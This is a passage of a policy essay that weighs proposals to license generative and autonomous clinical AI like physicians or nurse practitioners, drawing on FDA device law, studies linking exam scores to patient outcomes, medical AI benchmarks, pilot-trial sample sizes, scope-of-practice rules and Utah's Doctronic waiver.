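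In *Hey Watson, Can I Sue You?* (The Health Care Blog, 2017), Chung and Zink compared Watson for Oncology to a medical resident, a doctor still in supervised training. Three South Korean institutions had adopted this version of Watson for cancer care. Like a resident, it learned from experienced doctors and was starting to take on tasks such as giving patients information, but it could not decide on a treatment by itself. Chung and Zink wanted malpractice law to cover Watson's mistakes and the law to give it a status "akin to personhood".

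The place of training affected Watson's advice, as it does a resident's. Watson agreed with doctors at an Indian cancer center in 96% of 112 lung cancer cases, but with Korean doctors in only 49% of 185 stomach cancer cases. Chung and Zink blamed the low figure on Watson's training by doctors at Sloan Kettering, an American cancer center whose treatment choices differ from Korean ones. The two figures cover different cancers, and agreement with local doctors does not show that the advice was right. Still, the figures were an early reason to test a tool at each place that uses it.

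*Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (Sullivan and Schweikart, 2019) compares legal personhood with two alternatives. One would make everyone involved in using the system share the cost of an injury, without proof of fault. The other, from the legal scholar Nicholas Price, would hold doctors and hospitals responsible if they failed to evaluate the system properly. All these ideas deal mainly with compensation after an injury, and none would have required Watson to pass a test before it advised on a patient.

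### From compensation to licensing

In 2024 David Blumenthal, a former president of the Commonwealth Fund health care foundation, and Bakul Patel of Google applied the comparison to the period before a tool reaches patients. They proposed in *NEJM AI* that generative tools be trained, tested, licensed and supervised like clinicians, with counterparts to degree programs and continuing education, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) explains why they thought a new approach was necessary. The FDA generally asks a company to show that a product is safe and effective for very specific clinical purposes, and an LLM has too many uses for that.

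*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes an updated version of the proposal, which Patel and Blumenthal published in March 2026. They now call it "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism", and say that physician certification is no "literal blueprint". Either the FDA or a new public-private national board could certify tools and withdraw the certificate. It is hard to see how this differs from regulation. If hospitals may not use a tool that has lost its certificate, the certifying body is a regulator. Otherwise, the certificate is only advice, which a company under commercial pressure could ignore.

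Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, developed the comparison in more detail. A developer would seek a license for its base model, the general model underneath a product, and the licensing authority would specify what the model may do, as Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports. The closest human comparison is a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who sees patients under an agreement with a supervising or collaborating doctor, and not a fully independent physician. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, published the full list of parallels. In brief, they are:

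| Part of licensure | For clinicians | For generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the license | A degree, board examinations and supervised training | Tests of defined skills, then a supervised pilot at an accredited center |
| Scope of practice | Permitted services, patients and independence | The same limits, plus guidance on supervising each function |
| Hospital approval | Each hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | An AI committee grants local privileges and can switch the model off |
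| Continuing oversight | Further education and periodic assessment | Yearly retesting and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board can fine, retrain, suspend or remove | A board can order fixes, set probation, suspend or remove |
| Liability | Clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers may all be liable | Clinician and hospital for restricted or riskier functions, developer for more autonomous ones |

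In *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*, Pearson writes that Bressman and colleagues presented licensing as a "more agile" approach at a time when the Trump administration favored light regulation. Licensing may be more adaptable than device review, but it is not obviously lighter. A company that now files one 510(k) submission would face examinations, a supervised pilot, annual retests and a disciplinary board.

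*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) starts from the shortage of doctors. It mainly concerns autonomous AI, meaning agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how this might work at a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The agent would pass the exams doctors take, then see patients there while clinicians reviewed its cases. It would then receive a license for defined tasks in that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The license would last a year or two, and the agent would hand serious cases to a human.

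Bergman argues that better tools for doctors can stretch the existing workforce only so far, and that only autonomous AI can add real capacity. This overstates the case, since training more clinicians also adds capacity, though slowly. The shortage is a reason to allow autonomous AI, but it does little to show whether licensing is the best way to control it. A clinic with no doctor has the greatest need for an autonomous agent, but it also has the fewest people who can notice the agent's mistakes.

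### Who would issue the license, and for what

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal digital licensing board to run the system. If existing bodies had to run it instead, the FDA would assess models before release so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Hospitals with AI expertise would run the supervised pilots, and state medical boards would handle discipline, while a federal body kept their standards consistent.

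Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. States would have to honor its certificates but could still set rules on supervision and scope of practice. Bergman thinks this needs a statute because a president cannot override state law by executive order. The plan would be a large change, because Congress has mostly left the states to decide who may practice medicine. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would instead have states license the AI.

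When Penn LDI interviewed the two together, Bressman was less particular about the institution and would accept either the FDA or a new office, as long as one body set the standards. Bressman also accepted that states would keep experimenting in the meantime, but wanted them to write clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms".

The proposals also differ over what receives the approval:

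| Proposal | AI it covers | Who approves | What they approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Blumenthal | Generative AI in clinical care | The FDA or a new national board | The clinical tool |
| Bressman and colleagues | General-purpose models, many under supervision | Ideally a new federal board | The base model, within a set scope |
| Bergman and colleagues | Agents that decide without case-by-case review | A new federal office | An agent for defined tasks in one setting |
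| The FDA's discussion paper | Generative AI devices | The FDA | The finished product as patients or clinicians will use it |

Licensing a base model could cover hundreds of products with one decision, but the same model can support both a cautious reference tool for doctors and a chatbot that talks to frightened patients at night, and each company adds its own instructions, data and software. Bergman seems right that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." The FDA also wants to evaluate the finished product, and its proposed confidential files on base models would reduce some duplication.

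### The reasoning step by step

The proposals vary in emphasis, but most of them rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Device law works best for narrow products that change little.
2. LLMs do many things, change often and pass through several companies.
3. Medicine already governs broad, fallible judgment through licensure.
4. Regulators should therefore adapt the methods of licensure to clinical AI.

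The claim about device law has good support. In *From Software to Practitioner*, Dattani (2025) lists the assumptions that Bressman and colleagues find in that law: a fixed algorithm that the FDA can review once, a narrow purpose such as classifying lung lesions, and a single manufacturer in control. According to RAPS, the FDA now doubts that its methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative AI. But much of the present gap exists because many tools are never submitted to the FDA for review. In *Regulation of Health and Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2025) describes health AI as falling between agencies and often outside the laws on medical products, privacy, research and quality of care.

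LLMs are certainly broad. One model might interpret a scan, adjust a dose and counsel the patient, and no developer could list every use in advance. A deployed LLM more often changes because a company releases a new version or rewrites its instructions than because it learns from each use, as some supporters of licensing describe. A company can give notice of an update, and a regulator can require it to.

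Having several companies involved is probably the least serious problem. As Covington explains, the FDA holds the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it, even if another company built the underlying model. The agency has asked how that maker could detect and respond to changes in a model it does not control, for instance through contracts or technical controls. This approach does not cover a doctor who uses a general chatbot, where there may be no device maker.

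The case for regulating clinical AI through something like licensure is that doctors, too, are licensed without being tested on every illness. Examiners test a sample of what doctors need to know, supervisors watch them work, and a hospital or board can step in later. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the idea "a clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the paper by Bressman and colleagues. They find the comparison plausible because generative models make mistakes much as people do, through missing knowledge or a lapse of judgment.

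Society has also used licensure, with its standards and continuing oversight, to deal with practitioners whose competence patients could not judge. According to Penn LDI, Bressman and colleagues compare today's worries about AI's invented answers and declining performance to late 19th-century worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors. This history doesn't show that the same approach will work on software, and licensing can also protect established practitioners from competition.

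Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts the comparison between clinical AI and physicians. In Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, McCoy points out that an AI tool can produce humanlike answers without thinking like a person. It may do very well on one test and fail badly on another, which McCoy calls its "fragile frontier". Testing a sample of skills works for doctors because human abilities tend to come together. A person who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly read a drug label, so examiners don't need to test for that. They would need to test a model for such basic skills, but a board examination written for humans leaves out the skills its writers assumed everyone had.

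McCoy's point weakens the argument for copying medical examinations but not for adapting them. Testing, supervised trials, limits on use and later monitoring make sense for software that nobody can test exhaustively, and a regulator can require them without declaring the software a professional.

### Whether software can be punished or have duties

A doctor who loses a license loses a livelihood and often a reputation, so the threat of suspension encourages care. It has no such effect on software, which has nothing to lose. Patients also can't easily sue software. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that the law has no framework for suing a machine (*When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?*).

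But suspending a doctor is also meant to protect future patients, and switching off a model does this at least as well. The threat of lost sales can deter the developer instead. Bressman and colleagues propose that the developer apply for the license, so that there is a company to hold responsible, and that the developer be liable for functions the AI performs more independently.

This is a good answer as long as the license names a company. Allain's plan to make the software itself a legal person would weaken the answer. Watson has no money, so its insurance would pay for the injury, and the hospital that owned Watson would pay for the insurance. The developer might then have little reason to correct the fault. Another version of the objection is that a program which always calculates the odds cannot be negligent. Allain had a better reply to this version. A court can ask whether a reasonable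 physician would have given the same treatment, and this question does not depend on what went on inside the software.

Professional duties are harder to transfer from doctors to AI tools. Doctors are supposed to admit mistakes that nobody noticed and to refuse an employer's instruction if it would harm a patient. A developer can program its product to report errors, but the developer also decides what counts as an error and may lose money when the product reports one. A license can impose duties on the company and let outsiders check whether it meets them, but it cannot make the product an independent professional who might disobey the company.

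### One mistake repeated across thousands of patients

A period of supervision that is long enough for a new doctor may be far too short for a model, because a model can handle many more patients. Suppose a tool completes 3,000 supervised cases without a serious error. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year would make about two serious errors a year, while a model that handles a million patients would make about 1,000.

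Doctors' mistakes also vary, which gives patients some protection. A second doctor may catch what the first one missed, but the same model, asked again, may well repeat its error. Axios reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) that the agency might compare a generative device with a median clinician, or with the consensus of a qualified panel. A median standard is reasonable for one practitioner among many, but it looks too low for a model that might replace thousands. Chevon Rariy, a member of an FDA advisory committee, warned Craven that a poorly designed tool may not just reflect existing inequities but "amplify them at scale".

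Supporters of licensing can reply that scale also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. An error that each doctor makes once a year may never look like a pattern, but 1,000 similar cases from one model should stand out if somebody collects the records, and a single update can correct them all. Bressman told Medscape that stronger oversight after release was perhaps the most important part of the proposal, and that such oversight was "not the strength of the FDA".

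Suspension is also harder when many patients depend on the same model. If a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the work. If it suspends an agent that staffs hundreds of rural clinics, those clinics may have no other clinician, and the board will face pressure to keep a doubtful product in use. A developer could begin at a few sites and expand only as the evidence grew, while each clinic kept a way to reach human clinicians. The license would be stricter than a doctor's, which covers a whole state from the first day.

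### When an update changes the practitioner

A doctor may improve with experience or get worse with age, but rarely changes suddenly, whereas a new version of a model can behave differently everywhere it is used at once. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning the tests every year, and Bergman proposes renewing licenses every year or two. Under either schedule, a model could be updated several times between reviews.

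A developer can rerun an examination on each new version of the software and keep the old version in use until the new one passes, which a hospital cannot do with a surgeon. Repeating the supervised trial is harder because it takes time and involves real patients. Requiring another trial for every small update would lead companies to delay useful corrections, much as they once had reason to leave a mediocre locked algorithm alone. But if no update required one, a license could end up covering a product that nobody had tried on patients.

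After an update, evidence about the old version of a tool is useful only if it still predicts how the new one will behave. It probably does after a corrected spelling or a new drug price, but probably not after a change of base model, even if the product keeps its name. Device law partly addresses this through predetermined change control plans. But according to Digital Health Insights, the FDA has also asked what should happen when a developer cannot fully specify future changes during testing. A licensing board would face the same question, so this objection counts against both device regulation and licensing.

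### Who has the expertise

State medical boards know how to judge a doctor's conduct, but Thompson and Snyder's doubts about whether they can review software apply here too. Rittenberg and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" whether a similar body could develop the expertise needed for AI. They also think some central regulation will still be necessary, because someone has to examine a model's particular dangers before it reaches patients. They consider the question of who is responsible for its errors unresolved.

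The usual reply to the expertise objection is to create a body that has the expertise. Bergman proposes that this body set standards with the organizations that accredit residency programs and hospitals and the specialty boards that certify doctors. These organizations know what good care looks like but have less experience working out why a model fails after an update. Patel and Blumenthal accept that the country would first have to develop organizations with both medical and technical competence. The objection is therefore about time and money, and a new office could meet it if Congress funded one.

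The case for regulating clinical AI like a physician is weaker if state boards handle discipline. A board that received a complaint about an AI prescription would need the developer's records, the exact version in use and someone able to reproduce the error. It would also need to know whether the same thing had happened in other states. Few of these tasks resemble an inquiry into a doctor's behavior, and a federal investigator could do them once for all states. Bergman advises states to leave the certification of competence alone and focus on areas such as supervision and enforcement, which seems a better use of their knowledge.

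### Whether existing law could do the same work

In *Healthcare AI Regulation*, Coleman (2024) argues for keeping the FDA's software categories and approval routes, with temporary regulatory sandboxes for products that don't fit them. Coleman, a visiting fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, thinks existing agencies have the relevant experience and that a larger bureaucracy would duplicate their work. A bad product can harm patients, but so can a delay in releasing a good one. Coleman also worries about rules that favor established companies, which licensing could do, since Google can pay for a long supervised trial more easily than a startup can. Gottlieb's plan for tools that inform doctors would impose even fewer requirements on developers.

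The FDA's discussion paper shows how far the agency might extend device law. RAPS reports that the agency cites two recent papers favoring regulation based on medical training, licensing examinations, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation. The FDA then adapts the idea to its own powers. As Covington reads the paper, the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. If the FDA carried out this approach well, it would achieve many of the aims of the licensing proposals without issuing a license.

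Regulators could instead judge an AI tool by whether patients do better with it, which is what patients care about most, whatever its examination score. DAIC's *Paper Calls for Patient-first Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2024) describes a *JAMA* article which objects that no federal regulation requires anyone to evaluate AI tools for harm or benefit to patients. Judging by outcomes works well for a sepsis alarm, where a hospital can count deaths, but less well for an LLM that answers thousands of different questions, because no single outcome covers them all. A supervised trial could measure outcomes for the most common and most dangerous uses, so this approach may work better as part of licensing than as a replacement for it.

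The rules for medical laboratories offer another approach to regulating clinical AI. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) finds that quality requirements for laboratory testing overlap with those that clinical AI needs, and proposes adapting the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal law on laboratories. The law already provides for oversight of technology where it is used, which would suit a tool whose accuracy varies between hospitals. This approach also avoids the question of whether software resembles a person. But a laboratory produces results for someone else to act on, so the approach is less suitable for an AI agent that decides on treatment.

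McCoy expects safeguards to accumulate piece by piece, some through malpractice suits, with no single system becoming dominant. That may be the most realistic forecast, but safeguards that result from lawsuits come only after patients have been harmed.

How much licensing adds depends mostly on how independently the AI acts. When an LLM advises a doctor, the doctor already has a license and a legal duty to the patient, so better device law and careful hospitals could provide most of the oversight needed. Rittenberg and colleagues think existing frameworks are adequate for many single-purpose tools. For an agent that prescribes alone, however, FDA authorization could establish safety and effectiveness but would not by itself grant the power to prescribe, which state law reserves to licensed people. Lawmakers would have to grant that permission separately and decide who could withdraw it, whether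 or not they called it a license.

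## Examinations and supervised trials before use

A state lets a doctor prescribe alone only after years of examinations and supervised work. The Federation of State Medical Boards sets out the requirements in *About Physician Licensure*. Every state requires a medical degree, a pass in a national licensing examination and at least one year of supervised training after medical school, and some require two or three years. Most doctors take the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination. Students usually take the first two parts before they graduate and the last during residency, the supervised training that lasts three to seven years depending on the specialty. Many boards limit the number of attempts, and they also check an applicant's health, work history and criminal record. Most doctors also pass a specialty board's examination, which isn't required for a license but helps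 them get hospital privileges.

According to Penn LDI's summary, Bressman and colleagues propose that AI tools take "AI national board examinations" in place of a medical degree and the USMLE, and complete a supervised pilot in accredited "implementation centers" in place of residency. Bergman and colleagues would use the doctors' own examinations. Bergman told Penn LDI that an agent should score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three USMLE steps and pass any relevant specialty examination. It would then have to perform well enough on a set number of patients under supervision. The Cicero Institute's model bill offers a two-year provisional license for a similar purpose.

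Bergman's standard is higher than the one for doctors, who only have to pass. But *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs already get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, so the standard would exclude few of today's leading models. The examination is therefore useful only if a high score helps predict the quality of care that patients will get.

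### Whether examinations predict good care by doctors

Researchers cannot randomly assign exam scores to doctors, so they compare doctors' past scores with their patients' later outcomes. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) covers 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure under the care of 2,525 Pennsylvania doctors who had graduated from foreign medical schools. After adjustment for how sick the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, 20 more points on the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE was associated with a 4% lower risk of death in the hospital. Twenty points is about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who scores higher than five out of six colleagues.

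A later Pennsylvania study covered nearly 200,000 stays for five common conditions. Patients of doctors with higher scores again died less often, and they went home sooner, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the data with a method that separates the doctor's influence from the hospital's. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death. Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and doctors for 5%.

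*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients under 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients), comparing doctors within the same hospital. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the specialty board's examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 patients. By 30 days, the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%.

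Gray and colleagues also found that milestone ratings, the grades that residency programs give trainees for knowledge, patient care and professionalism, predicted none of the outcomes when given at the end of training. Patients of highly rated doctors had a death rate 2.7% higher than patients of low-rated doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that ratings in emergency medicine also barely correlate with examination scores, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.12 for the clinical knowledge test. These findings suggest that an AI "residency" should not end with a rating based on supervisors' general impressions of the product. They do not show that residency is useless, because every doctor in Gray's study had completed one.

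Much of this evidence comes from the organizations behind the examinations. Abulela's study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to USMLE data. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, 2024), which sets the examination in the study. Still, the results agree across several examinations and groups of doctors. ABIM (2025) found the same pattern with the tests that practicing doctors take to stay certified, and in Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links bad results in postgraduate examinations to later discipline. The true effect is probably somewhat larger than the mortality studies show, because their data exclude people who never became doctors because they never passed the licensing examination.

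### What happened when people used the models

Bean and colleagues tested whether medical knowledge in a model reaches the person who needs it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves as the patient, decide what to do and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the person would normally use at home, which was usually a web search or their own knowledge.

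When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People who weren't assigned a model chose the right action about as often as those who were, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

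The transcripts show two reasons people didn't benefit from the models' knowledge. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, because people often didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then had trouble picking out the right suggestion, since only 34% of the conditions the models proposed were correct. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

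High examination scores did not reliably predict how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of licensing examinations, covering the same conditions as the scenarios given to people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. A developer can't solve this problem by having another LLM play the patient. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios.

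The models date from 2024, and the participants were not sick. Newer models know more, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in this study, and *CARE-Bench* (2026) suggests that part of the main problem remains. It tested how well 11 models, including GPT-5.5, judge how urgently a patient needs care. When a patient had not given enough information, the models often recommended nonurgent care when they should have asked a question. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes a related point about studies in which models do well with the "limited information" available at triage. Physicians had already organized that information in writing, whereas a real patient may not know which details matter.

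### How often the advice could do harm

Licensing examinations mostly consist of tidy questions that each have a best answer. The NOHARM benchmark tests for potentially harmful advice in messier cases. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

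Wu and colleagues tested 20 well-known LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, with the clinical tools lowest. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Models that all do very well on medical knowledge tests can therefore differ more than eightfold in their rate of potentially severe errors, so a licensing body has good reason to test for it.

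The figures overstate how often patients would be hurt. The grading software often counts a step as missing if the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, and every LLM did better. Even a mediocre model might therefore help a patient who would otherwise get no advice, though no doctor would be there to correct its omissions.

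### Why a score says less about a model

An AI model may have seen the examination questions in ordinary training, which would be cheating for a doctor. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* raises this concern about an NYU Langone study in which three general models beat two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models train on huge public datasets that include medical examinations, and OpenAI, which makes one of these models, also created one of the tests. In another study, NOHARM, the clinical tools outperformed the general models, so the two studies support opposite choices for a hospital deciding between the two kinds of product.

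Examiners can detect such leaks by keeping some questions private. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases, withheld the rest, and deliberately made two models memorize the public ones. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a large gap would expose a model that had learned the answers. No other model had such a gap. An AI board examination could work the same way, but the private questions would have to stay secret even from the developer, whose servers usually run the model. For this reason, Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical tools not to retain the test data.

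Wording is a harder problem. For each NOHARM case, specialists approved ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should have made no difference to the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases. The format of the question can matter even more. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that one test found ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this percentage rests on four written cases. When its researchers put the same four cases to six models in four formats, the share of underestimated emergencies ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%. Overall accuracy on the full set of 60 cases stayed between 79% and 84%, so a pass mark based on it would have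 missed the change that matters most to a patient.

Examiners also take many abilities for granted in a person, as McCoy argued about the "fragile frontier". No board examination checks, for example, whether a doctor knows which country the patient is in. Bean and colleagues report that a model told a British user, in a single conversation, to call part of an American phone number and then Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

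Examiners also assume that a candidate can resist a colleague's mistake, because examination questions don't include someone else's wrong guess. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models by giving them a clinician's faulty reasoning along with the case and counting how often they repeated the harmful next step. Ten of the models never consistently repeated a potentially fatal step. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would have removed those errors for these 10 models, but would not have been enough for the other 11.

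Physicians are too slow to grade thousands of free-text answers from every new version of a tool, so benchmark developers increasingly use LLMs as graders. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a benchmark that uses a jury of several models, cites research by Nasser in which LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues got much better results by having their grader only match each recommendation to the list that physicians had already rated. The grader agreed with physicians (0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78). An AI board examination should probably be built this way, with physicians deciding in advance what counts as dangerous.

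### Trials with clinicians

A supervised trial can catch problems that written tests miss. The best-known was at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and warn of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated visits for errors, and clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

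This study is much closer to ordinary practice than any benchmark. But OpenAI and Penda ran it themselves, and fewer recorded errors do not prove that more patients recovered. The result also depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it, so a clinic that only switched on the same software might see less benefit. Penda's clinicians made every decision, so the study supports using AI to check clinicians' work but provides little evidence about an agent working alone.

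Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study using written cases instead of patients. They had 101 American physicians each write plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians did better when they could use AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out many of the AI's good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both they and the model actually did.

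As with Bean's volunteers, the model's score alone did not predict how well doctors performed with it. Later testing has to account for how clinicians use and misuse AI advice. A licensing body must therefore test whatever combination of people and software it plans to approve.

### What a supervised pilot would have to measure

That requirement makes it difficult to judge autonomous agents. While clinicians review every case, the patients' results reflect the work of both the agent and the clinicians, but the license would let the agent work without them. The pilot therefore has to record what the agent decided before anyone corrected it. Reviewers should also write their own plan for at least a sample of patients before they see the agent's. Someone who only reads the agent's plan will notice a dangerous drug more easily than a missing test, and NOHARM suggests that missing steps are the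 larger problem.

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but a pilot would rarely be large enough to use them. To compare two groups with event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose an agent improved on ordinary care by as much as Gray's top quarter of doctors improved on the bottom quarter, cutting the share of patients who die within seven days from 3.5% to 3.22%. A trial would need about 65,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial in a clinic, where far fewer patients are close to death, would need even more.

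Diagnostic errors are common enough for a pilot to measure. If physicians found one in 20% of ordinary visits and the agent reduced that rate by a relative 16%, as at Penda, the pilot would need about 2,300 visits per group by the formula. More would be needed if only a few clinicians saw all the patients, because visits to the same clinician tend to be similar. A pilot of this size is realistic for a few health systems. It could also count return visits and hospital admissions, which would show whether fewer errors made any difference to patients.

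A pilot of an agent that decides whom to send to a doctor should count missed emergencies separately from needless referrals, because a single accuracy score wouldn't show how often each occurs. The models in *CARE-Bench* made both mistakes, often sending people with minor problems for care they didn't need and telling people with urgent problems that they could wait. The pilot should also track what patients do after using the agent, since participants in Bean's study often heard the right answer and did something else.

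Whether the agent passes may depend on what it is compared with. At an academic medical center, the alternative is a doctor down the hall. At Bergman's rural clinic, it may be a wait of several weeks. The same agent could correctly be judged worse than ordinary care at the medical center and better at the clinic.

Choosing a trial site is harder than the proposals suggest. Bressman's implementation centers would have the staff to review cases properly and the expertise to work out why the software failed. But Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, warn that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, the users' training and the setting. A good result at an implementation center might not carry over to a clinic with one nurse and a poor internet connection. Bergman would hold the trial in the clinic, where the result would be more relevant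 but reviewers would be scarce. A reasonable compromise is to start at a center and then run a smaller trial at a few clinics of the kind the license would cover, with clinicians reviewing the cases remotely. Each hospital or clinic that adopted the agent later would still need to test it on its own patients.

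## Scope of practice: which tasks an AI may perform, and how independently

Passing a supervised trial would show that an agent can handle certain tasks for certain patients. A regulator would still have to decide what the agent may do afterwards and whether a clinician must approve its decisions. States make these decisions for human clinicians by defining a scope of practice, which is the set of tasks, patients and degree of independence that a license allows.

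### How scope works for nurse practitioners and physician assistants

A doctor's license covers all of medicine, so professions with narrower licenses make a better comparison for AI. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs without a doctor's involvement in roughly half of US states. Elsewhere they need a written agreement with a doctor, who may have to review some of their charts or approve the kinds of drugs they prescribe. Some states drop this requirement once a nurse practitioner has enough experience. Their training also limits which patients they can treat, so someone who trained to treat children shouldn't run a heart clinic for adults. Physician assistants usually work with a doctor or medical group that decides much of what they may do.

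States often widen these limits when doctors are in short supply. In recent years, Utah has extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists. Doctronic, the company in Utah's program for AI prescription renewals, cites this history in its proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

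A state could use the same three limits to set an AI agent's scope of practice. For example, it might let an agent renew blood pressure drugs for adults who have taken the same dose for a year, but require a doctor's approval for anyone with kidney disease. An agent's scope could be far more detailed than a person's, because software can apply hundreds of rules without omitting one.

An AI's scope of practice would need to be more detailed than a clinician's. A physician assistant who is renewing a prescription and hears the patient slur a word will stop and call for help, although no statute mentions slurred speech. An AI agent may fail to detect the slurred speech, or may detect it and continue with its questions. Its license would have to state when it must hand a case to a person, and its trial would have to test whether it does. A nurse practitioner's scope applies to thousands of people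 with similar training, whereas two AI products that do the same job can have quite different weaknesses, so states would probably have to set scope one product at a time.

### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah's program lets AI do only one task, renewing prescriptions that have run out, which normally requires a prescriber's authorization. Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, began using its AI for renewals in January 2026. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the program the first of its kind in the country.

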